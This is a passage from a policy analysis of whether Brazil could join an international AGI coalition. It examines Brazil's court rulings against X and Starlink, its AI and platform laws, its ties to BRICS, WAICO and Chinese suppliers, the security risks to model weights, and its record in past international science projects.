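The ban also shut out more than 20 million users, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. According to the Inter-American Law Review, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights considers blocking a whole platform an extreme measure that must meet strict legal conditions. JOTA's *O caso Telegram* (2023), about an earlier threat to suspend Telegram over a message to its users, doubts that any court would close a newspaper for printing the same text. The timing of the ban added to suspicion because municipal elections were approaching. According to the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2024), the pro-market Partido Novo asked the court to overturn the ban and alleged that it was meant to silence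 Moraes's political opponents.

Critics' strongest case concerns Starlink. Moraes argued that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" because Musk directed both, and that Brazilian courts already hold such groups jointly liable in labour, civil and tax cases. He also cited article 50 of the Civil Code, which lets a judge disregard a company's separate legal identity when its owners have abused it. But since a 2019 reform, belonging to an economic group has not been enough by itself under that article. The Marco Civil makes a foreign company's Brazilian branch liable for the company's fines, not a separate business with the same controlling shareholder. SpaceX also had other investors, who bore part of the cost of a dispute about X. A lawyer quoted in Crusoé's *O saldo da briga entre Moraes e o X* complains that Starlink was drawn into the dispute without due process.

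The suspension was harsh, but it followed a known rule and an explicit warning, and it ended when X complied. The seizure of Starlink's money and the fine on VPN users are much harder to defend, because they punished people and a company that had not disobeyed the court. A foreign partner could therefore have predicted that the STF would act against X, but not that it would also act against Starlink and VPN users.

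### The rules since 2024

The STF widened platforms' responsibilities in June 2025. Article 19 of the Marco Civil had made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them, as Covington's *Brazil's Supreme Court to Strike Down Internet Governance Safe Harbor Clause* (2025) explains. The leading case began with a fake Facebook profile used to insult a woman's friends. Facebook removed the profile only after a court order, and the woman sought damages, according to the Global Network Initiative's *From Shield to Scrutiny*.

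The justices held by eight votes to three that article 19 is partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable if it ignores a user's notice about criminal content, although defamation cases still require a court order. It must also act against the worst material, including terrorism, child abuse and attacks on democracy, without waiting for a notice, and is liable if it systematically fails to do so. The ruling requires internet companies operating in Brazil to keep an office and a representative there with full power to carry out court orders. X's offence in 2024 would now explicitly breach a rule set by the full court.

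This decision concerns third-party content, so it does not settle who is responsible for an AI model's answer. An AI developer would find it harder than a social network to argue that someone else wrote the words.

Congress added rules to protect children online in September 2025 with Law 15.211, known as the ECA Digital, which took effect in March 2026. It covers digital products that minors in Brazil are likely to use, wherever the provider is based. Providers must take measures such as checking users' ages and offering parental controls. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million for each violation, and courts can suspend a service. General-purpose chatbots probably fall under this law, since many teenagers use them.

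The broader AI bill, PL 2338, has moved more slowly. The Senate passed it in December 2024. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies took it up in 2025 but had not finished by the end of that year, and it is unclear whether the Chamber has voted since. The Senate's text would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk ones such as medical diagnosis, and require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. Regulators could suspend an AI system or fine a company up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue, with the same ceiling of R$50 million. The text exempts systems used only for national defence, and research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The bill would therefore affect the coalition mainly when the coalition sold a model in Brazil, not while it was training one.

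### A court order against the coalition's model

Suppose Brazil has joined the coalition as a non-founding member. Brazilian customers use the project's model over the internet, and it runs on computers in the founders' countries. Prosecutors show a judge that the model gives dangerous advice to teenagers who ask about self-harm in Portuguese. The judge orders the project to correct the model within five days or stop offering it in Brazil. The project's board refuses, saying that a hurried change could undo months of safety testing and that the treaty gives the board sole authority over the model.

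The judge would first have to decide whether anyone can sue the project. Treaty organizations usually have immunity from lawsuits, and their property, offices and archives are safe from search and seizure. Their staff have immunity for official acts. The United Nations has almost complete protection under a 1946 convention, which in return requires it to provide another way of settling private disputes. Organizations that do business with the public often have less protection. The World Bank's founding agreement allows outsiders to sue it in countries where it has an office or has appointed an agent to receive court papers. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the bank's private-sector lender in American courts over some commercial activities. A project that sold AI to customers would resemble the World Bank more than the UN, so Brazilian negotiators could reasonably ask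 for limited immunity.

If the treaty did grant the project full immunity, STF precedent would require the judge to dismiss the claim against the project itself. In 2017 the court held that nobody can sue an international organization in Brazil if a treaty in force there gives it immunity, unless it has expressly waived that immunity.

The board might still lose access to Brazil. When Moraes blocked X, he did not need to touch any of its servers abroad, because Brazilian internet providers carried out the block. Those providers have no immunity, and neither would a local company that resold the project's services. The effect of the project's immunity would depend on what the judge ordered:

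| Order | Who could carry it out | Would the project's immunity prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block access from Brazil | Brazilian internet providers and app stores | No; the treaty would also have to forbid Brazil to block the model |
| Stop sales or pay a fine | A Brazilian reseller | No |
| Filter the model's answers for users in Brazil | The project | Yes, unless the project waived it |
| Retrain the model for all users | The project | Yes, and the judge could not enforce the order abroad anyway |
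| Seize project hardware in Brazil | Brazilian police | Yes, if the treaty protected the hardware |

The board could then complain that Brazil had broken the treaty. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its courts do and cannot use its own law as an excuse. Even a Brazilian president who wanted to comply could not overrule the judge. Under Brazilian law, most treaties rank as ordinary federal statutes, and the STF can strike them down if they conflict with the constitution. The constitution also says that no law may prevent the courts from considering a threat to someone's rights. The judge could therefore act lawfully in Brazil while putting the country in breach of the treaty.

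In practice, Brazilian courts would control whether people in Brazil could use the model, while the board would control the model itself. A tribunal created by the treaty could decide whether Brazil owed the project compensation, but it could not order internet providers to restore access. The board's most powerful response would be political, since a supermajority of members could threaten Brazil's standing in the project and therefore its trade in AI. That would be out of proportion to one judge's order, and it would confirm Lula's complaint about powerful groups that govern other countries without their consent.

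Six clauses could prevent most of this:

1. The project keeps a representative in Brazil who can receive court papers and act on them. This would remove the immediate cause of X's suspension.
2. National law governs how people use the model within each country, while the board governs training, weights and security.
3. The project builds in the means to filter answers or switch off a feature for a single country, so that a court has a milder option than a complete block.
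4. Court orders apply only within the country that issues them. In a 2025 report, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives accused Brazilian officials of regularly ordering platforms to remove content worldwide, and founders would not let one country's judge change the model for everyone.
5. Creditors can claim only against the project, not against its members or shareholders. MacAskill would let large companies buy equity, and some of them would have Brazilian subsidiaries with bank accounts.
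6. A neutral panel hears disputes within weeks. Temporary blocks stay in force meanwhile, and a member does not lose its good standing because one of its courts made a reasoned order.

The fifth clause is a direct response to the Starlink case. However, a company with a small stake in the project would be in a better position than Starlink was, because Moraes's argument depended on one man controlling both businesses.

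The second clause would not be enough if the project placed hardware in Brazil, because a court investigating the model might want experts to examine the machines, which could expose the weights. The treaty would need to make the equipment immune from seizure and give Brazilian judges another source of evidence, such as supervised testing. The Brazilian Cloud raises the reverse problem, because ministries that used the model might put public data beyond the reach of Brazilian courts.

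No treaty could rule out a clash, since the STF might later find one of these clauses unconstitutional. The clauses that divide authority would be safer than any meant to stop Brazilian judges from hearing cases at all.

### What the episode predicts

Brazil's critics see the X case as a warning to anyone who invests there. Experts interviewed in Gazeta do Povo's *X Suspension and Starlink Account Freeze Undermine Legal Certainty* expected both the ban and the freeze to deter foreign investment. The US government later cited Brazilian rulings against platforms when it imposed tariffs and sanctions. A founder with this view would expect the STF to disregard inconvenient treaty clauses, or a single justice to disrupt the project for weeks before colleagues reviewed the decision. In the X case, Moraes's colleagues reviewed the ban within three days, but they approved it.

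Other democracies have also restricted foreign technology. In April 2024, Australia's online safety regulator told X to take down content worldwide, according to a letter cited by the House Judiciary Committee. The same month, the US Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Both countries are on MacAskill's list of founders. The closest precedent for an AI model is from Italy, where the data protection authority forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023. Even so, Brazil's ban on X was unusual. ABC News notes that bans on the platform have mostly been limited to authoritarian governments, and it lists China, Russia and Iran among the other countries that have imposed one.

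A coalition should want members with independent courts. One of MacAskill's main fears is that a government will use AGI to seize power, and a court able to stop the president from misusing the technology would help guard against this. The X case is poor evidence that Brazil has such a court, because Lula's government supported the ban. The STF provided better evidence in April 2020, when it ruled that states and cities could impose Covid restrictions over then-President Bolsonaro's objections.

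Brazilian authorities can also settle disputes over AI without a confrontation. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. Meta complied and agreed to inform users and make objecting easier. The authority let it resume on 30 August, the day Moraes suspended X.

The risk to the founders also depends on what they need from Brazil. If a Brazilian court blocked the model, Brazilian users would lose access and the project would lose sales, but the founders would keep their secrets and their control over training as long as the weights were stored elsewhere. The X case is therefore a stronger argument against putting critical hardware in Brazil than against admitting the country as a member.

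No treaty protected X, so the STF's treatment of international organizations is a better guide to how it would treat the project. A Brazilian who had worked on a UN Development Programme project sought compensation under Brazilian labour law, and the labour courts ruled in his favour. The STF overturned their decision in 2013 because Brazil had agreed to the UN's immunity by treaty. A dangerous AI model would put much more pressure on the justices than an employment claim did, but the founders could reasonably expect the STF to give serious weight to a clearly written immunity clause.

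## BRICS, the Shanghai AI organization and Chinese suppliers

A treaty could protect the project's machines from Brazilian judges but not from spies, so founders worried about theft would ask about Brazil's ties to China. The risks vary greatly by type of tie. Signing a declaration commits Brazil only to words. Joining an organization brings dues, meetings and some pressure to align its policies. Buying a computer system may give the supplier's engineers access to it, and an outsider needs that kind of access to copy model weights. Declarations and memberships have more bearing on how Brazil would vote in the coalition and whether it would enforce the trade rules.

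### The BRICS statement on AI

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, when Brazil chaired the group, and adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. The group had eleven members by then. Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa had belonged for more than a decade, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were newer members. The statement has no legal force and does not give members access to each other's technology.

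The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and affirm each country's right to develop AI and regulate it within its own borders. On intellectual property, they want to balance owners' rights against the public interest and the transfer of technology. They also want data and creative work protected from unauthorized use by AI developers, and the owners paid fairly. They favour open-source cooperation, in which developers publish software or models for others to use and change.

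*Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, an analysis by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa for Data Privacy Brasil, notes that the leaders also express concern about AGI. The leaders want AI research and governance to be spread across several centres of power, with the Global South leading. This conflicts with MacAskill's design more directly than anything in the G20 texts, because his project would have a monopoly on building AGI. It would also keep its weights secret. The practical conflict is smaller for Brazil, since it could keep adapting and publishing open models below the frontier threshold.

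Rodrigues and colleagues compare the BRICS leaders' statement with one issued in June 2025 by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Both groups support a role for the UN. The Freedom Online Coalition emphasizes human rights and names ways to protect them, such as risk assessments and due diligence by companies. It also wants civil society to take part and points to forums where this already happens, including the Internet Governance Forum. BRICS leaders put more weight on digital sovereignty and economic development, and do not specify how the UN should do its work. They also see a larger role for public institutions in monitoring and correcting disinformation, while the Freedom Online Coalition stresses freedom of expression.

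All nine of MacAskill's proposed founders belonged to the Freedom Online Coalition when it issued its statement, although the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave. Brazil might therefore disagree with these countries about who should take part in governing AI and how far governments should police speech. The disagreement may be smaller than the texts suggest, because Brazil tried to give civil society a larger role in BRICS when it held the presidency.

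Adopting the statement is a poor predictor of whether a country will work with Washington. India adopted it with the other BRICS members and joined Pax Silica seven months later.

### How the Shanghai organization works

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards. Brazil and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as 曹 and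 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the agreement article by article. Its purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap in access between countries and deal with AI's risks together. The organization may work only on civilian AI. Its functions include:

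- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- training people and sharing good practice;
- coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- supporting joint research and open-source development;
- promoting global governance of AI that converges with the UN's work.

A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members are present. China could not carry a decision alone. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough, which is less than half the full membership.

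Members pay annual contributions on a scale the Council bases on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the money does not distort the organization's purposes. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

Magliveras worries about the organization's early months, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two of the three members would make a quorum, and he says a single vote in favour could then be enough to pass a decision. This is true only if the other member present abstains, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. But he is right that an organization of three could hardly claim to represent the world.

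It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may confuse the two. Unless a third state has ratified with little publicity, WAICO still needs a third state to ratify.

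### What Brazil agreed to

Esther Dweck, the minister whose department is designing the Brazilian Cloud, represented Brazil at the signing, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Brazilian government presented WAICO as a way to connect countries that need AI with those that offer it. It also mentioned training, coordination of national strategies, open-source projects and cooperation with the UN, according to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026). The government said membership would follow Brazil's internal procedures, including possible ratification.

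Brazil does not appear to have ratified the agreement. Until it does, it owes no contributions and has no vote. As a signatory, it has a weaker duty under the general law of treaties not to defeat the agreement's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

Five months before the signing, Lula said that China's planned organization could not replace the universality of the UN. His government may see no contradiction, because WAICO is meant to work towards convergence with the UN. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI initiative that China began in 2023 and said every nation needed a seat at the table. This supports the view that a credible link to the UN makes a limited group easier for Brazil to join.

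The signature also makes Brazil's non-alignment look lopsided, because Brazil has signed China's agreement but not the *Pax Silica Declaration*. The other Latin American countries on SESEC's list of signatories to China's agreement are Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The list includes none of the Latin American countries that have signed Pax Silica or are likely to. An American official could reasonably ask whether Brazil treats the two powers alike. Brazil could reply that any state may apply to WAICO, while Washington has been more selective about its partners.

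Nothing in Magliveras's account of the agreement would oblige Brazil to buy Chinese equipment, hand over data or stay out of other groups. The most likely legal conflict concerns trade. One of WAICO's purposes is an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI, and Brazil would have difficulty reconciling that aim with the coalition's trade rules if China was not in good standing. Brazil could leave WAICO, but the notice period would keep it a member for at least a year, so it would be simpler to settle the matter before ratifying.

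Common standards could have a slower effect. SESEC asks whether WAICO will remain pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. If Brazil wrote its public tenders around standards that Chinese companies already met, those companies would win more contracts. WAICO could also help them win contracts by matching buyers with suppliers. Membership would then indirectly increase the risk to the coalition's secrets by leading to more contracts for Chinese equipment.

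### The computing centre with Huawei and iFlytek

Brazil already has one such project, the Rio de Janeiro computing centre, which it announced a month after the WAICO signing. The national research network, RNP, plans to set it up with Huawei and iFlytek. Press reports put the cost at about R$1.2 billion (roughly US$230 million), slightly more than the Macaíba supercomputer's.

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and the Ascend series of AI chips, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. iFlytek began with speech recognition and now develops language models, which it trains on Huawei hardware. The United States put both companies on its Entity List in 2019, so American suppliers generally need a licence to sell them American technology.

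American officials fear that Beijing could order Chinese suppliers to spy. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. Huawei denies having spied for the government and says it would refuse to do so. Security officials worry about cases such as the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and equipped. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union's leadership denied the report.

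How much the Rio centre could expose would depend on what the coalition had given Brazil:

| What Brazil has | How a Chinese supplier or its staff might exploit it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models over the internet | Collect many answers and use them to train an imitation | Limits on accounts and monitoring of unusual use |
| Frontier chips | Rent or borrow computing time, or arrange the chips' resale | Inspections and control over who uses the machines |
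| Confidential research | Read documents through shared systems or learn from colleagues | Separate accounts, networks and staff |
| Model weights | Copy them through maintenance access or a hidden flaw in the equipment | Storage abroad, or a separate site without Chinese equipment |

**Weights** are the most serious case. Suppose the project stored a model with one trillion parameters in Brazil, using one byte for each. The file would be one terabyte. An intruder with full use of a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a research network, could copy it in

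(8 × 10¹² bits) / (10¹⁰ bits per second) = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabit a second, the same theft would take about three months, which would give the guards time to notice. This kind of limit would help even if the supplier of some other part of the system was untrustworthy.

The Rio centre would be separate from the site where Huawei's engineers work, so they could reach the weights only through a connection between the two, such as a shared administrator account or a technician who worked at both. RNP would therefore be a poor choice to run anything secret for the coalition. It links universities and research institutes across the country and operates a login system that many of them share, which gives an intruder more ways to move between sites.

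MacAskill's design removes most of this risk, because a non-founding member like Brazil would hold no weights. Chinese staff in Rio could not copy weights stored only in data centres abroad. They could still question the model over the internet and train an imitation on its answers, as American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing. But people can do that from any country where the model is sold, so admitting Brazil would add little to the risk.

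**Chips** would be a more immediate concern, since coalition members could buy them. Even the entire Macaíba machine would add little to a Chinese frontier developer's computing power, but the gain would be more significant if membership let Brazil buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

The Rio centre might also conflict with existing American rules. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. If RNP installed Ascend chips, Brazil could have a legal dispute with Washington even if nobody stole anything. An equipment list would show the founders whether the centre used these chips.

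**Research** is harder to contain because people remember what they learn. A short description of a better training method could be very valuable to a competitor and easy to send, even over a slow connection. Brazil has few AI specialists, so the same people might be in demand at both the Rio centre and the coalition's laboratories. The coalition could require them to choose between the two. It would also have to protect board papers, which might describe new capabilities or security failures. As a voting member, Brazil would probably see some of these papers even if it held no model weights and did no research.

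Brazil has separated sensitive systems from Chinese equipment before. Huawei has supplied Brazilian telecommunications companies for more than two decades, and the Bolsonaro government did not ban it from commercial 5G networks despite American pressure. But before the 2021 auction of 5G frequencies, the government planned a separate network for federal agencies, with stricter rules that in practice shut Huawei out. The coalition could ask for a similar separation without requiring Brazil to remove Chinese equipment everywhere.

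### Trade with China

Trade also gives Beijing influence that does not depend on access to any computer. China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009. In 2024 it bought about 28 per cent of Brazil's exports, compared with 12 per cent for the United States. Soybeans, iron ore and crude oil made up about three-quarters of Brazil's sales to China.

China could restrict imports of Brazilian soybeans in retaliation if Brazil applied the coalition's trade rules, even though those rules would not cover soybeans. China did something similar in 2020, when it restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Australia did not withdraw its request, and it found other buyers for much of what it could no longer sell to China. China had lifted most of the restrictions by the end of 2024.

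About a third of Australia's exports go to China, a larger share than Brazil's, and Australia is on MacAskill's list of founders, so trade dependence on China cannot by itself disqualify Brazil. Australia has an American security guarantee and a long record of sharing intelligence, which may make it more willing to accept the losses from a dispute. Brazil has neither, but it supplies around 70 per cent of China's imported soybeans and would be difficult for China to replace.

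Chinese pressure would matter most when the coalition voted on China. If members were deciding whether China was still in good standing, for example, Beijing could threaten Brazil's farmers to win Brazil's vote. Even a small vote might be decisive if the count was close to the required supermajority.

The trade rules could also affect a much larger project than the Rio centre. TikTok, whose parent company is China's ByteDance, has promised to invest more than R$200 billion in its data centre in Ceará, over 150 times the reported cost of the RNP project. The data centre is meant for the company's own services, and the treaty would have to specify whether hosting them counts as AI-related trade. If it does, and China is not in good standing, Brazil could lose one of its largest foreign investments by joining the coalition. That would be a stronger reason to refuse than losing the Huawei contract.

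### States with ties to both camps

Several countries that now cooperate with the United States on AI have ties to BRICS or WAICO, so such ties do not rule out cooperation. The table compares Brazil with three of these countries.

| State | BRICS | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Founder | Signed in July 2026 | No known signature |
| India | Founder | Not on the list of signatories | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
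| UAE | Member | Not on the list of signatories | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
| Kazakhstan | Partner country, without full membership | Signed in July 2026 | Reported signatory |

BRICS countries do not act as a bloc on AI. Seven of the eleven members appear on SESEC's list of WAICO signatories, while India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt do not.

**India** belongs to the smaller Pax Silica group, but it has its own reasons to be wary of China. After soldiers from the two countries fought on their disputed border in 2020, India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and it later kept Huawei out of its 5G trials. India therefore lacks the kind of tie to China that would most worry the founders about Brazil, so its acceptance does not show that they would overlook Chinese suppliers in a national AI centre.

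**The UAE** is a closer comparison because its AI industry used Chinese equipment. G42, the country's leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei hardware as part of an understanding with the US government before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. In May 2025, G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a large data centre that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The page of MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* carries a headline that the United States has relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE, following its support in the conflict with Iran.

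Washington treated Chinese equipment in the UAE as a problem that G42 could fix, and the country's BRICS membership did not prevent the deal. If OpenAI runs its best models at Stargate UAE, their weights will have to be there, under the control of American operators. This is the nearest precedent for keeping valuable weights in a BRICS country. But it is a commercial arrangement that the companies can end, and the UAE had money and military cooperation to offer that Brazil may not be able to match.

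**Kazakhstan** is the most useful case for judging WAICO membership alone. Its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The government gave reasons much like Brazil's, including access to expertise and a narrower technological gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went further, telling the conference in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

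If the reports that Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica are right, Washington has accepted a partner that openly supports the Chinese organization. But Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium and has other minerals that the United States wants. A government can buy minerals from a country without trusting it with secrets, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* does not give signatories access to model weights.

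The proposed founders have had Chinese suppliers too. Huawei provided much of Germany's 5G network, and in 2024 the German government agreed with operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core by the end of 2026 and replace critical management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. Britain has ordered its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Allies did not require either country to be free of Chinese equipment before sharing intelligence with it, but both countries accepted a deadline for removing it from sensitive systems. The founders could reasonably require Brazil to accept a similar deadline before letting it host the project's hardware.

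## Brazil's record in other international technology projects

A deadline for removing Chinese equipment would help the coalition's founders only if Brazil met it. They could judge how likely that is partly by whether Brazil paid what it owed, delivered what it promised, accepted inspection and protected restricted technology in earlier projects. The evidence comes mainly from space, astronomy and nuclear energy, and covers about 35 years under presidents with very different politics.

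### Hardware for the space station

On 14 October 1997 Brazil and the United States signed an arrangement on the International Space Station. Under the terms published in the U.S. Department of State's *Space Cooperation* (1997), the Brazilian Space Agency would build six items of equipment and deliver them to NASA, most of them between November 2000 and December 2003. The main item was the Express Pallet, a platform for mounting experiments on the outside of the station. In return, NASA would give Brazil, from its own share of the station, space for experiments, up to 0.45 per cent of NASA's resources on board (such as power and crew time), and one stay for a Brazilian astronaut.

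Brazil's position was weaker than that of a non-founding member in MacAskill's design, because it was not a partner in the station and had no vote. NASA had the final say on designs, would control Brazil's equipment in orbit, and would represent Brazil on the boards that planned how the partners used the station.

SpaceNews values the hardware Brazil promised for the International Space Station at up to $120 million over five years. Sergio Gaudenzi, who later ran the Brazilian space agency, gave the same figure, but Flight International put the cost at $200 million. In July 2002 the science minister, Ronaldo Sardenberg, wrote to NASA that the pallet would cost far more than Brazil could afford, according to *Brazil cancels plans to contribute to ISS* (2002). Brazil then reduced its offer to one item worth $8 million to $10 million, according to Gaudenzi's interview with United Press International,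 carried by SpaceDaily. In May 2007 the United States asked to end or suspend the arrangement, and Brazil agreed the next month to suspend it, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007). Brazil delivered none of the six promised items.

Brazil gave up the pallet because of budget problems, not because of Congress or a change of government. The arrangement took effect on the day it was signed, so no vote in Congress delayed it. Fernando Henrique Cardoso was president at both the signing and the cancellation. In between, he released money to restart the work, according to Aviation Week's *Brazil's president orders funds released for International Station*.

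The fall of the real probably made matters worse. Under the arrangement, Brazilian suppliers were to do most of the work, but SpaceNews reports that Brazil would have spent most of the $120 million abroad. Boeing, for example, had a contract to provide design and engineering support (Boeing 2000). Between October 1997 and July 2002, the real lost more than half its value against the dollar, which more than doubled the cost in reais of foreign work.

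Brazil may not have broken the space station agreement by withdrawing, since both governments' duties were subject to the availability of funds. Brazil could use the station only once its equipment was working in orbit, so NASA lost a useful component but had given Brazil little. Brazil's astronaut, Marcos Pontes, eventually flew in 2006 on a Russian Soyuz. Jorge (2005) reports that the flight would cost Brazil about $10 million, on top of a similar sum already spent on his training.

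### Accession to the European Southern Observatory

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) is an intergovernmental organization that runs some of the world's most powerful telescopes, in Chile. Brazil's science minister signed an agreement to join it on 29 December 2010, three days before Lula's second term ended. According to ESO, the entry fee was €130 million, which Brazil could pay in instalments over ten years. ESO had not offered instalments to any earlier applicant. It also excused Brazil from an extra charge for its next giant telescope and let Brazil's annual dues rise slowly until 2021. Including annual dues, membership would have cost about €270 million over a decade.

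After a Brazilian minister signed the treaty to join the European Southern Observatory (ESO), both houses of Congress had to approve it and the president had to ratify it. The government did not send it to Congress until early 2013. Congress approved it on 14 May 2015, but neither Dilma Rousseff nor her successor, Michel Temer, ratified it, according to Physics World's *Brazil suspended from European Southern Observatory* (2018). ESO's council suspended the accession process in March 2018, and Brazilian astronomers lost their equal access to the telescopes on 1 April (ESO, 2018).

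Congress was slow, but the executive was responsible for the failure. By the time Congress voted, Brazil was in a deep recession. Rousseff lost office in 2016, and Temer's government was committed to austerity. The president of Brazil's astronomical society told Physics World that the science ministry had changed heads six times in seven years. Money and political turmoil explain only part of the failure. In 2013, before the recession, nobody in the executive was pushing for the agreement, according to a *Nature* article republished in Brazilian Space's *Brazil Delays Stargazing Pact* (2013). A Brazilian astronomer also pointed out that the country had spent more than €290 million renovating one football stadium for the 2014 World Cup.

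ESO arranged its incentives differently from NASA. For more than seven years, Brazilian astronomers could compete for telescope time on the same basis as members, while the country made nominal payments of €4 million a year. ESO withheld votes and, in most cases, industrial contracts until ratification. Astronomers therefore had most of what they wanted, which may have weakened the pressure on Brasília to ratify. The agreement remains legally valid, and Brazil's position in ESO is still on the agenda in *II Plano Nacional de Astronomia* (2026), the Brazilian Astronomical Society's summary of the new national astronomy plan.

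### Projects Brazil has paid for

Brazil does complete some commitments. It became an associate member of CERN in 2024, though after more than a decade of negotiations. It also paid about a third of the $30 million to $40 million cost of SOAR, a telescope in Chile that it built with American partners, according to Sesc São Paulo (2004). Brazilian companies made the dome and some of the instruments.

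Brazil's longest commitment is to China, with which it agreed in 1988 to build Earth-observation satellites under the name CBERS. The two countries have launched several since 1999, and Brazil uses the images to monitor deforestation in the Amazon, among other things. The programme has survived every change of government since. *Decreto nº 12.496, de 9 de junho de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) brought an agreement on the next satellite into force in June 2025.

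In the SOAR telescope and CBERS satellite projects, Brazil spent much of its money at home and had a public institute that needed the results. The space station required large payments abroad, and ESO's fees would have left the country in euros. These four projects are a small sample, but they suggest that Brazil would more reliably build an evaluation centre or supply electricity for an AGI coalition than buy equity in dollars year after year. Brazil never paid its ESO bill, and a seat on the coalition's board could cost several times as much.

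Brazilian astronomers still report a lack of funding. SAB's *Subcomissão de infraestrutura observacional e instrumentação astronômica* (2025) surveyed Brazilian projects with a total cost of R$2.9 billion and estimated that R$1.8 billion was still missing. The figures came from project leaders and do not add up exactly, because the missing amount and the R$1.45 billion counted as already raised exceed the total cost. The survey warns that the shortfall could damage Brazil's credibility abroad, and lists exchange rates and fragmented national funding among the causes.

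The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI, because Brazilian presidents have risked little politically by neglecting a telescope. Lula has campaigned on AI, and ministries and companies would notice if Brazil lost access to chips or models for not paying. But that pressure would depend on the coalition withholding something Brazil wanted until it paid, as NASA did and ESO mostly did not.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

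Brazil has a better record of accepting inspections than of making payments. In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina each built uranium enrichment plants outside international control. Such plants can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

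The system works in four steps:

1. The operator of each plant records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays there.
2. The national nuclear authority checks the records and sends them to ABACC.
3. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They weigh material, take samples, and check seals and cameras.
4. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, usually inspects alongside them but draws its own conclusions. It does this under an agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA, which took effect in 1994.

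Most of the inspectors work for nuclear institutions in their own countries, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions. They understand the technology, and each country has a reason to inspect its neighbour carefully.

The main test is an accounting one. If a plant starts a period with a quantity *B* of uranium, receives *R*, ships out *S* and ends with *E*, the material unaccounted for is

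(*B* + *R* − *S*) − *E*.

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of material, receives 500, ships 400 and ends with 1,098. Two kilograms are missing. The inspectors have to work out whether measurement error could explain the difference or somebody has taken the material.

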